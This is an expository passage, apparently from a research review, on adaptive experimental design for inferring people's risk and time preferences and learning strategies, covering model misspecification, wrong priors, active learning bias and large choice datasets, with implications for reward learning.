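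- a 90% chance of losing $10 and a 10% chance of winning $10
- a 50% chance of losing $20, a 49% chance of winning $5 and a 1% chance of winning $50

The gambles lose $8.00 and $7.05 on average, so someone who follows expected value takes the second. Ray set each person's wealth at the $20 they received for the experiment. Losing $20 would then leave them with nothing, and the theory predicts the first gamble for every level of risk aversion he considered. If we set wealth at $1,000 instead, even the most risk-averse version predicts the second. A person who was risk-averse about their total wealth would therefore have looked like someone who follows expected value.

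Ray assumed that people make errors at a fixed rate. To test whether this mattered, he simulated people whose errors follow the noisy-rational model, and BROAD identified their theories about as accurately as when errors occurred at a fixed rate. He explains that the method avoids questions whose options are close in value, at least early on, because they would not separate the theories well. This result is reassuring for theories as different as these, but not for similar weighting curves, where the experimenter has to ask such close questions. The test also used only simulated choices, so it does not show whether the 57 real participants would have been assigned the same theories under the noisy-rational model.

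### Whether participants manipulated the questions

Ray tested whether participants would answer dishonestly to get better questions. He told 30 of the 57 that an algorithm was using their choices to select questions, and that they might gain by choosing gambles they did not like. These participants earned $9.00 on average, and the others earned $9.44. The two groups had similar response times, and the mix of theories that fitted their choices did not differ significantly. Most said they had not tried to manipulate the questions, and the few who had tried found no method that worked.

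Ray also calculated that someone who followed expected value could earn 8% more over ten questions, or about 75 cents in this experiment, by perfectly manipulating which questions came next. This would require knowing every question that each possible series of answers would lead to. Earnings varied so much that the difference between the two groups' averages has a standard error of about $2.50, so the comparison could not have detected a gain this small. The better evidence against manipulation is that it would be hard to do and would earn so little.

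An experimenter can also remove people's motive to mislead the algorithm by choosing the paid question from all possible questions, not just those the person answered. But people would then have less reason to take each question seriously.

### Five theories of delayed payment

In another experiment, Ray gave 40 people 50 adaptive choices between smaller, sooner payments and larger, later ones. The payments ranged from $5 to $50 and were up to 90 days away. The candidate theories included exponential, hyperbolic and quasi-hyperbolic discounting. A fourth subtracts a fixed dollar cost from any delayed payment. The fifth, generalised hyperbolic discounting, has an extra parameter that lets it vary from nearly exponential to strongly hyperbolic.

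Generalised hyperbolic discounting fitted 20 people best, exponential discounting 11, the quasi-hyperbolic theory four, the fixed cost theory three and the simple hyperbolic curve two. But 13 people always chose the larger amount, whatever the delay, and Ray reports that generalised hyperbolic discounting described them best. If all 13 are among the 20, it was the best fit for only seven of the 27 people who ever chose the smaller payment, compared with 11 for exponential discounting. The 13 may simply have followed the rule "take the larger amount", which was not one of the candidates. The results barely changed when Ray widened the range of parameters to allow for people who prefer to wait.

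The weak support for present bias may be partly due to how Ray paid people. He sent all payments, even the immediate ones, to a debit card or as a gift card so that they would be equally convenient. This avoids confusing impatience with the trouble of collecting money later, but a gift card is probably less tempting than cash.

Ray's simulations for this experiment again used fixed error rates of up to 20%. The main risk is in classifying people as exponential or generalised hyperbolic discounters, since the two models can be almost identical. Some people's classification could change under a noise model in which errors are more likely on close questions.

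### Differences between people

An average can hide much of this variation. The four people who fitted quasi-hyperbolic discounting had an average present-bias factor of 0.68, which is a strong bias. If the other 36 had no present bias, the group average would be 0.97. A reward learner that applied this average to everyone would treat most of the four people's bias as part of their values and correct everyone else for a bias they did not have.

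Correcting for an error that someone does not make can be just as misleading. Suppose a person who follows expected value is indifferent between $90 for certain and a 90% chance of $100. A learner that used Tversky and Kahneman's median curve would give the 90% chance a weight of 0.71. It would then estimate that $90 is worth only 71% as much to this person as $100, and that they care a great deal about the last $10.

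Fitting a theory to each person avoids this, but it takes a fair number of questions. In Ray's experiment on risk, the overall ranking of the theories stopped changing after about 20 questions. BROAD identified one participant as following expected value after about ten questions, but for another it did not distinguish between the two versions of prospect theory until the last five. Adaptive questions can instead be used to build up one person's weighting curve step by step. *Fast and Simple Adaptive Elicitations*, by Bertani, Diecidue and colleagues, illustrates this by recovering curves from an earlier study in simulations.

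Some of the differences may not be lasting traits. Frydman and Jin (2023), in *On the Source and Instability of Probability Weighting*, found that people's valuations of lotteries respond more to changes in probability within the range they have come to expect. They explain this with efficient coding, the neuroscience principle that the brain represents common stimuli more accurately than rare ones. If this explanation is right, a person's weighting curve depends partly on the gambles they have seen recently.

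That is a particular problem for adaptive experiments, which show different gambles to different people. Two people who start out alike could make one different choice by chance, see different probabilities from then on, and end up with different curves. Experimenters could check for this by later showing the same people a common set of gambles and then running a second session. If their curves became more alike, the first session had probably created some of the differences between them.

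## Adaptive experiments on delayed rewards and learning strategies

In a study of delayed payments, Ray looked for the theory that best fits each person. Other experimenters choose one theory and use adaptive questions to measure its parameters for each person. If the theory is that people discount hyperbolically and choose noisily, those parameters are the discount rate k and the rationality parameter β. A reward learner needs both, because someone who often takes the smaller, sooner payment may be impatient or careless.

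In *Rapid, precise, and reliable measurement of delay discounting*, Ahn, Gu and colleagues (2020) estimated k and β at once. Every question offered a hypothetical choice between some amount now and $800 later. ADO picked the immediate amount and the delay that should reveal the most about the two parameters together.

For comparison, the same people also answered questions chosen by a staircase, a conventional method that follows a fixed rule. It first offers a choice between $400 now and $800 after a delay, such as a year. If the person takes the $400, the immediate offer falls to $200, and if they choose to wait, it rises to $600. Each later change is half the size of the one before, down to $12.50. Six choices at each of seven delays, from a week to ten years, make 42 questions.

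Ahn and colleagues tested 58 students on two visits about a month apart, with two sessions of each method per visit. They also tested 35 patients in treatment for substance use disorders, and 808 online workers, who answered only adaptive questions. Reliability here means how closely the estimates of log k from two sessions on the same day agree, with 1 meaning perfect agreement.

| Group | Adaptive questions needed for 0.9 reliability | Staircase questions needed | Uncertainty in log k, adaptive | Uncertainty in log k, staircase |
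|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students, first visit | 7 | Not reached in 42 | 0.122 | 0.413 |
| Students, second visit | 6 | 39 | 0.098 | 0.537 |
| Patients | 11 | 27 | 0.073 | 0.371 |
| Online workers | 11 | Not tested | 0.339 | Not tested |

An uncertainty of 0.122 means that k is probably within about 13% of the estimate, while 0.413 means within about 50%. Two of the staircase entries seem inconsistent with the maximum reliabilities Ahn and colleagues report: 0.903 for the students' first visit and 0.892 for the patients. In both cases the staircase's reliability ended up close to 0.9, so the main advantages of the adaptive questions were speed and precision.

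Estimates can be reliable after very few questions and still be crude. At the students' first visit, the adaptive sessions reached a reliability of 0.8 after only two questions. But if the computer always responds to the same answers in the same way, two answers can produce at most four different estimates, and a person who repeats their answers gets exactly the same estimate again. Ahn and colleagues advise caution about results from so few questions.

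Agreement between visits a month apart levelled off at about 0.8 within ten questions, probably because some students had become more or less impatient or approached the task differently. Ahn and colleagues also excluded people whose estimates were unusually uncertain, including 71 of the online workers. Excluding them makes sense in a study of measurement, but a reward learner cannot drop the people who answer erratically.

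### Telling impatience from noise

The estimated relationship between impatience and noise depended on the method. Under the staircase, students who seemed to discount steeply also seemed noisy, with correlations of at least 0.47. Under the adaptive questions, no correlation among students or patients exceeded 0.25, and all but one were statistically insignificant. Among the online workers, the correlations were 0.06 and 0.09. If impatient students were much noisier, the adaptive sessions should have shown it too, so the staircase probably created most of the relationship.

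An example with three people shows how the choice of questions can do this. Each person chooses $400 today over $800 in a year 73% of the time.

| Person | What $800 in a year is worth today | β per $100 | Takes $400 today | Takes $200 today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impatient and noisy | $200 | 0.5 | 73% | 50% |
| In between | $300 | 1 | 73% | 27% |
| More patient and precise | $375 | 4 | 73% | 0.1% |

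If all three are equally likely, the expected information gain is zero for the $400 question and 0.20 bits for the $200 question. Noise causes errors on both sides of a person's indifference point, the immediate amount they find exactly as good as waiting. Impatience moves that point. An experimenter can therefore distinguish noise from impatience by asking questions on both sides of it.

One early mistake can keep a staircase away from a person's true indifference point. Suppose $800 next week is worth $780 today to someone, but they mistakenly take the first offer of $400 today. The staircase then offers $200, $300, $350, $375 and $387.50, and they choose to wait every time. The offers never get near $780, and an indifference point of $394 would fit all six answers. The person's answers at other delays would contradict such steep discounting, so the fitted model is likely to overestimate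 both their impatience and the noise in their choices. An adaptive experiment could go back and offer a larger amount.

However, the low correlations are weaker evidence than they seem, because β was hard to measure. Ahn and colleagues found it much less reliable than k and could not satisfactorily explain why. An estimate that is mostly noise will correlate weakly with anything. The adaptive estimates of β did contain some information, since students with a low β at the first visit tended to show larger changes in k a month later, but this relationship was also weak.

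Part of the trouble may be that there are too few answers. Suppose a person with a β of 1 makes 42 choices between options one unit of reward apart. Even if the learner knew the person's values exactly, its estimate of β would have a standard error of about 0.35. Choosing the best possible gap between the options would only reduce the standard error to 0.23. A short experiment can therefore locate someone's indifference point quite precisely and still leave a lot of doubt about how noisy their choices are.

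### When to stop asking

The most informative questions tend to be hard because their options are almost equally attractive. For people who answered consistently, ADO narrowed to a few questions within ten trials and then kept repeating them. Ahn and colleagues mixed in some easy questions to prevent frustration. They suggest experimenters could instead stop once the estimates settle.

*Active Inference with People* (Gautheron, Jacoby and Harrison, 2026) describes a general system for running adaptive experiments online, which includes a stopping rule. A researcher writes a model of how people respond, and the software does the calculations while the participant waits. The researchers tested the system on 200 people with trivia questions about the solar system and American history. In the first experiment, which measured how much each person knew, the system stopped when no remaining question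 would provide enough information. It needed 30–40% fewer questions than a fixed test.

The researcher has to decide when to stop asking questions. By Gautheron and colleagues' rule of thumb, a threshold of 0.14 bits means the experiment continues as long as the next question is expected to reduce the uncertainty about a person's ability by at least around 10%. This can end an experiment too early if several questions would be informative only in combination. They suggest that the researcher could instead continue until the total uncertainty falls below a target.

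The second experiment looked for the trivia questions that best distinguish people with a college education from those without. Here the system scored each question by its expected information plus its expected usefulness for telling the two groups apart. It was up to three times as accurate as a fixed design at finding the best question. The advantage might be smaller in experiments on preferences, which, unlike trivia, have no answer key, so the experimenter has to infer which responses were errors.

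### Precise estimates of the wrong curve

Ahn and colleagues defend ADO partly on the grounds that Bayesian estimates converge on the truth as data accumulate, but this holds only if the model is right. If people do not discount hyperbolically, the range of plausible values for k will still narrow, but around whichever value best fits their answers to the questions the computer asked.

Consider a person who values $800 in a year at $400 today. In the hyperbolic model, their k is 1 per year. A 1% change in k would change the value of $800 in a year by $2, but the value of $800 in a month by only 57 cents. If the person's answers are equally noisy on all questions, the best questions for measuring k therefore have delays of around a year and immediate payments of around $400. But many other discount curves also value $800 in a year at $400 today.

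One alternative is exponential discounting, and another is the exponential-power curve, V = A · exp(−(aD)^s), in which s controls how sensitive a person is to the length of the delay. In *Formal Comparison of Dual-Parameter Temporal Discounting Models in Controls and Pathological Gamblers*, Peters, Miedl and Büchel (2012) found that this curve fitted a large collection of laboratory data better than the others they tried. The table shows what $800 is worth today under all three curves, with s = 0.5 for the exponential-power curve.

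| Delay | Exponential | Hyperbolic | Exponential-power |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | $755 | $738 | $655 |
| One year | $400 | $400 | $400 |
| Five years | $25 | $133 | $170 |

Three people with these curves would give much the same answers to questions about a year's delay. An experiment that concentrated on such questions would estimate k precisely, at about 1, for each of them. A second session would probably give the same estimates, because ADO often returns to the same small set of questions, as Ahn and colleagues observed across sessions and visits. So high reliability isn't evidence for the hyperbolic curve either. A reward learner that used that curve would value $800 in five years at $133 for the exponential discounter, who values it at $25.

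Using seven delays, as the staircase does, makes an experimenter more likely to notice that a curve has the wrong shape. A wrong shape may also cause some of the staircase's apparent imprecision, because all departures from the fitted curve are counted as noise.

Because one payment was always immediate, Ahn and colleagues' questions also could not separate lasting impatience from a bias towards the present.

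According to *A Model Guided Approach to Evoke Homogeneous Behavior*, adaptive methods for measuring discounting rely almost exclusively on the hyperbolic model, although comparisons of discount curves suggest that it may not be the right one. The paper proposes using one model to generate questions for each person, then testing how well several models predict unseen choices.

To test the shape of the curve, an experimenter needs questions on which the curves disagree. Doyle, Chen and Savani (2011), in *New designs for research in delay discounting*, show how to construct them. Every choice between a sooner and a later payment has a break-even discount rate, above which a person should take the sooner one. The break-even rate depends on the curve:

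| Question | Break-even hyperbolic rate per year | Break-even exponential rate per year |
|---|---|---|
| $400 today or $800 in one year | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| $100 today or $800 in five years | 1.40 | 0.42 |

A hyperbolic discounter with a rate of 1.2 takes the $400 in the first question and waits in the second. No exponential discounter could make both choices, because the first requires a rate above 0.69 and the second requires a rate below 0.42. An exponential discounter with a rate of 0.5 makes the opposite choice in each question. If the two break-even rates always rose together from question to question, neither person's answers would rule out the other person's discount curve. Doyle and colleagues can make the rates rise together, move in opposite directions or vary independently, so a questionnaire's author can create or remove this confounding.

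ADO can find such questions automatically if its candidates include several curves. The 2016 study in Cavagnaro's *On the functional form of temporal discounting* tested the method in simulations against several non-adaptive designs, then used it with people to compare six popular models. No single model was best overall, and each was inadequate in some way for the full range of behaviour people showed. This is a stronger conclusion than Ray's finding that different people fit different theories. If all six models have gaps, assigning each person the best of them will still leave some people badly described.

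One reason may be a shared assumption. Chang, Pitt and Myung point out in *Data-driven modeling of delay discounting identifies novel discounting behavior* that most models assume a simple monotonic relationship, in which a longer wait always makes a reward less valuable. No such curve fits someone who would rather receive a payment in a month than either today or in a year. They may have a good reason, such as a bill due next month, but a learner with only the standard curves would have to treat some of their choices as noise.

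### Strategies for finding rewards

In all these experiments, people know what each option offers. In a bandit task, they have to find out by trying the options, so their choices also depend on how they explore. An observer who does not know a person's strategy could mistake curiosity about an option for a preference for it.

Valentin and colleagues compared three models of how people explore. In the win-stay model, people tend to repeat a choice that was just rewarded, and otherwise use Thompson sampling, which favours options likely to be the best. In the greedy model, they usually take the option with the best record but sometimes pick at random, and they may also tend to repeat or avoid their last choice. In the hidden-state model, people switch between exploring and exploiting what they know, depending on their recent rewards and previous state.

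One of the two blocks that the method selected has two options that always give a reward. Win-stay players who find either option have little reason to leave it. Greedy players who dislike repeating themselves will switch between the two, because they lose no reward by doing so. If the options gave rewards 70% and 50% of the time, switching could also be a reaction to a loss, but here neither option ever produces a loss.

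In the other block, only one option ever gives a reward, and it does so only 60% of the time, so even a player who has found it will keep having losses. A player who uses Thompson sampling after a loss will soon be fairly sure that the other two options are worthless and will rarely choose them again. The greedy model's random exploration does not depend on what the player has learned, so late choices of the worthless options are evidence for that model.

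Valentin and colleagues recruited 326 people online and gave about half of them the optimised blocks and the rest conventional ones. Everyone then played three more blocks designed to measure the parameters of the model that fitted them best. In the optimised group, a neural network identified that model during the session and participants then played the blocks matched to it, so the procedure adapted to each participant once.

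The optimised blocks left less uncertainty about which model fitted each person and about that model's parameters. They also separated the parameters better. Valentin and colleagues measured how far one parameter could compensate for a change in another, given a single participant's choices. This compensation was significantly lower under the optimised designs for all three models. This is more direct evidence of separation than Ahn and colleagues' correlations, which compare estimates across people.

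But the two groups favoured different models:

| Blocks | Win-stay | Greedy | Hidden-state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| Conventional | 36% | 14% | 51% |

Valentin and colleagues assigned people to the groups at random, and the difference is far too large to be due to chance. They suggest that people may adapt their strategy to the situation, for example by using something like the greedy strategy when rewards are dependable. People may also carry expectations from one block to the next. None of the three models accounts for either possibility.

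Misclassification could also explain the difference, since conventional blocks were worse at identifying the true model in simulations. If conventional blocks made seven in ten greedy players look like hidden-state players, the optimised group's shares would become 37%, 14% and 49%, almost exactly those of the conventional group. Giving the same people both kinds of block would help show whether they really change strategy.

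A reward learner should prefer the optimised blocks if conventional ones merely misclassify people. But if people instead change strategy, a planner inferred from options that always give a reward might not apply to choices with uncertain rewards, such as investments, even if the estimate is precise.

Identifying a strategy also doesn't show whether it is an error. Valentin and colleagues mention boredom and curiosity as possible reasons for switching between two options that always pay. Switching loses no money, so a person who does it may enjoy variety, which would be one of their values.

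### An algorithm's design against the experts' choice

Experimenters might have thought of good designs without an algorithm. Balietti, Klein and Riedl (2018), in *Fast Model-Selection through Adaptive Design of Experiments Maximizing Information Gain*, tested this with a two-player game from an earlier economics experiment. The game has two possible states, a and b, and only the first player knows which one is real. The first player can stop, which gives both players 1 point, or go on. The second player then chooses left or right, with these payoffs:

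| State | Second player picks left | Second player picks right |
|---|---|---|
| a | First player 0, second player 2 | First player A, second player 0 |
| b | First player 2, second player 0 | First player 0, second player A |

The experimenter sets the largest prize, A, and the probability of state a. There are three candidate models. In one, both players follow the game's equilibrium, so the second player considers what the first player's decision to go on reveals about the state. In another, the second player ignores this clue. In the third, players base their expectations on how opponents have played so far.

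The algorithm recommended a probability of 0.5 and a prize barely above 2, the smallest allowed. The payoffs may explain this recommendation. If the second player thinks state a has probability q, left is worth 2q and right is worth A(1 − q), where A is the prize, so left is better when q is above A / (A + 2). With a prize of 2, this threshold is 0.5, and even a slight inference from the other player's move can change the decision. With a prize of 6, the threshold is 0.75, and players with different beliefs may make the same choice.

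Balietti and colleagues also emailed 811 researchers, mostly in economics and the behavioural sciences, and asked which settings would best separate the models. The 55 who completed the survey disagreed widely and had little confidence in their answers. The most common choice matched the algorithm's probability of 0.5 but set the prize at 6, the largest allowed. Many experimental economists think that higher stakes make participants more attentive. The algorithm's choice did not reflect this possibility because none of its models linked attention to the size of the prize.

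The team then ran the game online with five settings, including the algorithm's and the experts', and recruited 14 people for each. The algorithm's setting and the original experiment's, which had a prize of 3.33, separated the models most clearly. The equilibrium model did best overall, but the model of learning from opponents' past play did best under the experts' setting. With so few players per setting, that could have been due to chance.

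The disagreement led Balietti and colleagues to add a fourth candidate, a simple reinforcement-learning model in which players repeat whatever has paid off before. It fitted the data better than all three original models under every setting. The algorithm's setting had separated the original models well, but it was the results from the experts' setting, which the algorithm had rated as less informative, that suggested a model was missing.

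## When the candidate models or the priors are wrong

If Balietti and colleagues had run only the setting their algorithm chose, they might not have noticed that a model was missing. Every adaptive experiment carries this risk because it uses its models both to choose the questions and to interpret the answers. The risk is most serious under misspecification, meaning that none of the candidate models is the true one.

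Suppose we want to know how much we would have to pay a person to wait, for waits of up to ten hours. Unknown to us, the amount in dollars is the square of the number of hours, so the person wants $1 for one hour, $25 for five and $100 for ten. Our model assumes a fixed hourly rate. The person's answers vary by a few dollars, however long the wait is.

An answer that is $5 too high makes our estimate of the rate $5 an hour too high if the question is about a one-hour wait, but only 50 cents an hour too high if it is about a ten-hour wait. The ten-hour question is therefore always the most informative, and an adaptive experiment would keep asking it until it settled on $10 an hour. That rate implies $50 for a five-hour wait, twice what the person wants, but the experiment never asks about five hours.

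If we had spread our questions evenly, we would have settled on $7.50 an hour. That estimate is also wrong, but its root-mean-square error across all waits up to ten hours is $11, compared with $18 for the adaptive estimate. Asking more questions in the adaptive experiment would only make us more certain of $10 an hour.

The problem comes from combining a wrong model with unrepresentative questions. If our model had been a constant times the square of the hours, the ten-hour question alone would have given the right curve everywhere. If the person only faced ten-hour waits, the adaptive estimate would be the better one even with the wrong model.

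### When adaptive questions do worse than random ones

Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues study this problem, known as active learning bias, in *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias*. They first simulated 1,000 experiments of 100 questions each, in which the true relationship was a quadratic curve. When the model was a quadratic or a more flexible cubic, adaptive questions reduced the prediction error faster than random ones, though both reached the same final error. When the model was a straight line, adaptive questions led to a larger final error than random ones.

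The bias was also larger when the straight line was a worse fit to the true curve. The best questions for a linear model do not depend on the answers, so the questions were the same however badly the line fitted and cannot explain this difference. Any unrepresentative set of questions seems to produce more bias when the model is worse.

When Sloman and colleagues raised the model's assumed noise tenfold, the bias disappeared. The improvement was almost the same when they repeated the test with the original questions, so it came from the model's wider predictions rather than from a change in questions. Assuming more noise protects against overconfidence more than against a wrong estimate. In the waiting example, we would still estimate about $10 an hour, but we would be less surprised when the person accepted $25 for five hours.

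They found the same pattern with gambles. Each simulated person chose between nothing and a gamble that wins G with probability p and otherwise loses L. The model was a simple form of expected utility with one unknown, α, which bends the value of money:

V = p · G^α − (1 − p) · L^α

When the simulated people followed this formula, α could be learned faster from adaptive questions than from random ones, and the adaptive questions did no harm. When the people followed cumulative prospect theory, with loss aversion and probability weighting, adaptive questions led to worse predictions across the full set of 200 gambles. Assuming a β of 0.1 when the true value was 1 reduced the bias.

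The formula also shows how an experiment can leave out the question that would expose its mistake. For a coin toss to win or lose $10, V is zero whatever α is, so the model predicts that everyone accepts half the time. The answer therefore can't change the estimate of α, so the question's expected information gain is zero and ADO would never choose it. But a person who counts losses double, with an α of 0.5 and a β of 1, would accept this coin toss only 17% of the time, and twenty answers would usually be enough to show that the model was wrong.

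### Choosing questions with a doubtful model

Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, split a model's squared prediction error into three parts. In the waiting example, the adaptive estimate has a total error of 333 squared dollars, of which 125 is unavoidable because even the best hourly rate does not fit the person. The other 208 comes from settling on $10 instead of $7.50. The third part depends on whether these two errors point in the same direction. It is zero here, but in nonlinear models it can make the total larger or smaller.

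Their proposed rule scores questions by how informative they are, how closely they resemble the decisions the model will later have to predict, and how much they push the estimate in a direction that offsets the model's flaw. In their tests, this rule did better than rules that used only the first criterion, only the second, or only those two together. A reward learner could apply the second criterion if its designers knew roughly which decisions it would face. The third is harder to apply because it requires some idea of how the model is wrong.

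Another approach is to trust each answer less. Barlas, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference*, replace Bayes' rule with a more general one:

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(−ω × loss)

If the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that a model gave to the answer, and ω is 1, this is Bayes' rule. Lowering ω to 0.5 would weaken the effect of every answer. In the earlier example with the two money questions, the 30-day answer made present bias 4.5 times as probable as impatience, and with ω at 0.5 the ratio would be 2.1. The version that Barlas and colleagues mainly study also gives less weight to answers far from the model's predictions. They test it on a search for two hidden signal sources using measurements that are sometimes corrupted. Their method found both sources, and the standard method did not.

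Discounting surprising answers makes sense if they are slips. But surprising answers also come from biases that the model leaves out and from unusual preferences. A reward learner that discounted them would lose its best evidence that the model was wrong.

*Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* criticises earlier robust methods of this kind as ad hoc. It proposes choosing the design that does best under the least favourable conditions.

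Sloman and colleagues suggest simpler precautions, such as testing the model for misspecification and mixing in some exploratory questions. An experimenter could also start by fitting a flexible curve that assumes no particular formula, then use its shape to write a better model. But flexible curves usually lack parameters with a clear meaning, which a reward learner needs to separate values from biases.

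### When only the prior is wrong

An experimenter can have the right model and still start with the wrong prior over its parameters. In *Knowing what to know*, Sloman, Cavagnaro and Broomell call a prior misinformative if it differs from the true distribution of the parameters among participants. They find that the effects of a misinformative prior depend on whether the experiment is used to estimate a parameter or to choose between models.

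ADO can still estimate a parameter well when the prior is wrong. One set of simulations measured people's ability with 31 test questions. Even when the prior badly underestimated that ability, ADO gave better final estimates than a fixed test that started from the correct prior. The prior gave people's true ability a low probability but did not rule it out, so each response could raise that probability.

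In simulations of memory, ADO also beat a fixed set of delays under every prior tested. The prior mattered more in these simulations, and the fixed delays with the correct prior generally did better than ADO with a badly wrong one. By the end, a flat prior over the parameter values did nearly as well as the correct prior, so it is a reasonable default when an experimenter knows little about the participants and can ask enough questions.

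Choosing between models is riskier, because each model's prediction is an average over its prior. If the prior is wrong, even the true model can make bad predictions. For example, one prior in the simulations treats all parameter values between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Averaged over this prior, the power curve of forgetting predicts a 12% chance that a person will recall a word after 50 seconds, while the exponential curve predicts 1%.

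Suppose that people's memories follow the exponential curve but fade much more slowly than the prior suggests, so that they recall 41% of words after 50 seconds, the average in one of the simulated populations. Each word recalled is evidence against the true model. The first one multiplies the odds of the power curve over the exponential curve by about 12, while a first word forgotten would shift the odds only slightly the other way. A delay of 50 seconds is also close to the most informative one under this prior, so ADO would choose delays near it and collect this misleading evidence.

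In the simulations, ADO identified the right curve faster than ten fixed delays did when the prior matched the population. When the prior did not match, both methods favoured the wrong curve at first, and ADO favoured it more strongly. Both priors in this test could seem neutral. One was flat over the parameters, and the other made each model's predictions as varied as possible. Either prior was misleading when the population followed the other one.

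Enough data can correct a wrong prior, because the prior still gives the true model some probability. If the model is misspecified, meaning the true model is not among the candidates, the experiment cannot recover in this way.

Sloman, Cavagnaro and Broomell warn that the same problem arises whenever an experiment is designed to estimate one quantity and treats others as nuisances. If a reward learner treated biases as a nuisance, a wrong prior over them could lead it to infer the wrong values, and its choice of questions could make the mistake worse.

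One remedy is to estimate each model's parameters before trying to tell the models apart. Cavagnaro's 2016 study of delayed rewards used three quarters of its 80 questions for this. Other experimenters have used earlier participants' answers to improve the prior for later ones. Both approaches take extra time or data, and the second treats participants differently, which could be unfair in an exam. Sloman, Cavagnaro and Broomell tried scoring questions by what they reveal about models and parameters together, but this did not consistently help.

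They recommend simulating the whole experiment in advance with several different populations. If the simulated experiment identifies the right model in all of them, a somewhat inaccurate prior is less of a worry. They also suggest giving a bonus to questions whose value is uncertain, so that the experiment explores before it commits, but they have not tested this thoroughly.

### Slow progress with the right models

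ADO can underperform even when the true model is among the candidates. Aushev, Clarte and colleagues (2023), in *Online Simulator-Based Experimental Design for Cognitive Model Selection*, compared ADO with methods for models that can only be simulated, including their own BOSMOS. They gave ADO the exact probability of every answer, which the other methods had to approximate.

Aushev and colleagues' first task was a toy problem with two models, one in which a hidden number is positive and one in which it is negative. The experimenter chooses how much noise to add to each observation, and the best choice is to add as little as possible. They expected ADO to converge fastest, but its average error in estimating the number was still 0.03 after four observations, when the errors of BOSMOS and the other simulation-based method had rounded to zero.

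They attribute this to how they searched for designs. To keep ADO's running time close to BOSMOS's, they scored only 15 designs before each observation and probably missed the best ones. A finer search would help but take longer. The delay did little harm here, since ADO picked the right model at least 96% of the time after a single observation.

The more realistic tasks raise bigger doubts. For the power and exponential curves of forgetting, choosing delays at random worked about as well as ADO when both used exact probabilities. After 100 questions, random delays identified 98% of the people who followed the power curve and 82% of those who followed the exponential curve, compared with 96% and 82% for ADO.

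In a task with the same four theories of risky choice as the 2013 simulations, ADO did better than random questions for three of the theories. After 100 questions, it correctly identified 86% of the simulated people who followed weighted expected utility, 70% of those who followed original prospect theory and 81% of those who followed cumulative prospect theory. But it identified only 11% of those who followed expected utility, fewer than guessing would have. This is probably because weighted expected utility can produce almost exactly the same choices as expected utility.

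A good imitation of people's behaviour may reveal little about the process behind it. In the memory task, BOSMOS's error in reproducing people's behaviour fell from 0.24 after one question to 0.13 after 100, but the share of people who followed the power curve that it identified correctly also fell, from 30% to 24%.

### Fixed questions for thousands of people

Some researchers take the opposite approach and ask many people a very wide range of fixed questions, then use machine learning to look for models that the experimenters had not thought of. Because a computer generates the questions at random, the data are not skewed towards any candidate theory.

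The best-known example for risky choice is choices13k, a set of 13,006 choices between two gambles that Peterson and colleagues published in 2021. According to *From Predictive Algorithms to Automatic Generation of Anomalies* (2024), 14,711 online workers each answered 20 of the questions five times, for a total of more than a million decisions. *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions* (2019), which describes how the data were collected, reports an average of 16 participants per question.

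Peterson and colleagues used neural networks to search for the best version of each type of theory. They reproduced the historical progression from expected utility to prospect theory and then found a more accurate model that applies different utility and weighting functions to different problems.

Thomas and colleagues (2024) argue that part of this discovery reflects the dataset. In some questions, one gamble is better than the other in every respect, yet the online workers' choices on these were unusually close to 50–50. They suspected extra noise, perhaps because people pay less attention when answering online. When they added structured noise to a network trained on laboratory data, it predicted choices13k better than any other model not trained on that dataset. If they are right, a reward learner built on the newer model could treat inattention as a systematic feature of how people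 judge risk.

A follow-up, *Decision-Making under Combinatorial Risk* (2026), looks for models that people can read. It applies symbolic regression, which searches for formulas instead of training a network, to the choices13k questions with known probabilities. The search rediscovered expected utility and, among more complex formulas, prospect theory. The formula that predicted best was slightly more complex still. It assigns values to gambles much as prospect theory does, but predicts the choice from the advantages each gamble has over the other.

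Older theories remain useful for prediction. *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (2019) reports on a competition to predict choices between gambles, in which all but one of the submitted models used some behavioural theory. The competition had far fewer questions than choices13k, so machine learning models had less data to train on.

Binz and colleagues (2025) extended the large-scale approach beyond gambles. They built Centaur by fine-tuning Llama 3.1, a language model from Meta, on transcripts of 160 psychology experiments with more than 60,000 participants and 10 million choices. In nearly every experiment, Centaur predicted the choices of participants left out of the training data better than existing cognitive models did. It also predicted choices well after some changes to the tasks, such as a new cover story.

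Critics doubt that Centaur works the way people do. Bowers and colleagues gave it a memory test in which it recalled up to 256 digits, while people usually manage about seven. Others replaced a task's instructions with an order to choose option A, and Centaur often still gave answers that suited the original task. It may therefore rely partly on patterns in the transcripts that have little to do with the question. That would be especially a problem in an adaptive experiment, where the questions tend to be unlike those in earlier studies.

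### What large datasets can add to an adaptive experiment

Large datasets can supply candidate models. An experimenter who planned to compare expected utility with prospect theory could add the formula based on advantages, to reduce the risk that every candidate is wrong. A trained network can also help find questions that the candidates handle badly. *From Predictive Algorithms to Automatic Generation of Anomalies* trains a small network on 8,831 of the choices13k questions and uses it to generate anomalies, which are choices that a given theory cannot explain. Experimenters could add a few of these to an adaptive experiment to cover questions like the $10 coin toss, which ADO would otherwise skip.

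They can also supply priors, though choices13k is better suited to describing an average person than the differences between people. If half the answers to a question favour gamble A, everyone may be undecided, or half the people may always choose A and the other half never. The five repeats help to separate these cases on a single question. But 20 questions per person leave each person's loss aversion and weighting curve very uncertain, and the priors for an adaptive experiment have to reflect how widely these vary between people.

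No amount of such data can show which part of a choice is an error. *SimBench* (2025) reproduces one of the questions, which offers a choice between two gambling machines. Machine A has a 95% chance of paying $26 and otherwise loses $1. Machine B has a 95% chance of paying $21 and otherwise pays $23. Participants receive a tenth of the result as a bonus, or nothing if the result is negative, so machine A is worth $2.47 on average and machine B $2.11.

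A person who picks machine B gives up 36 cents on average. They may value a reliable bonus enough to accept that loss. They may have erred by giving the 5% chance too much weight or by overlooking the rule that a negative result costs them nothing. Or they may have clicked the wrong button.

Language models can generate possible explanations for people's choices. *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions* (2025) lists the mechanisms that a model generated for choices13k questions. The most common included equiprobability bias, which is the tendency to treat outcomes as equally likely, and optimism bias. The list also includes both overweighting and underweighting of small probabilities, and variety seeking, which could equally be a preference rather than a mistake. An experimenter could turn each mechanism into a candidate model and test its predictions,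 but would still have to decide which mechanisms to count as mistakes.

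## Reward learning from simulated people with known biases

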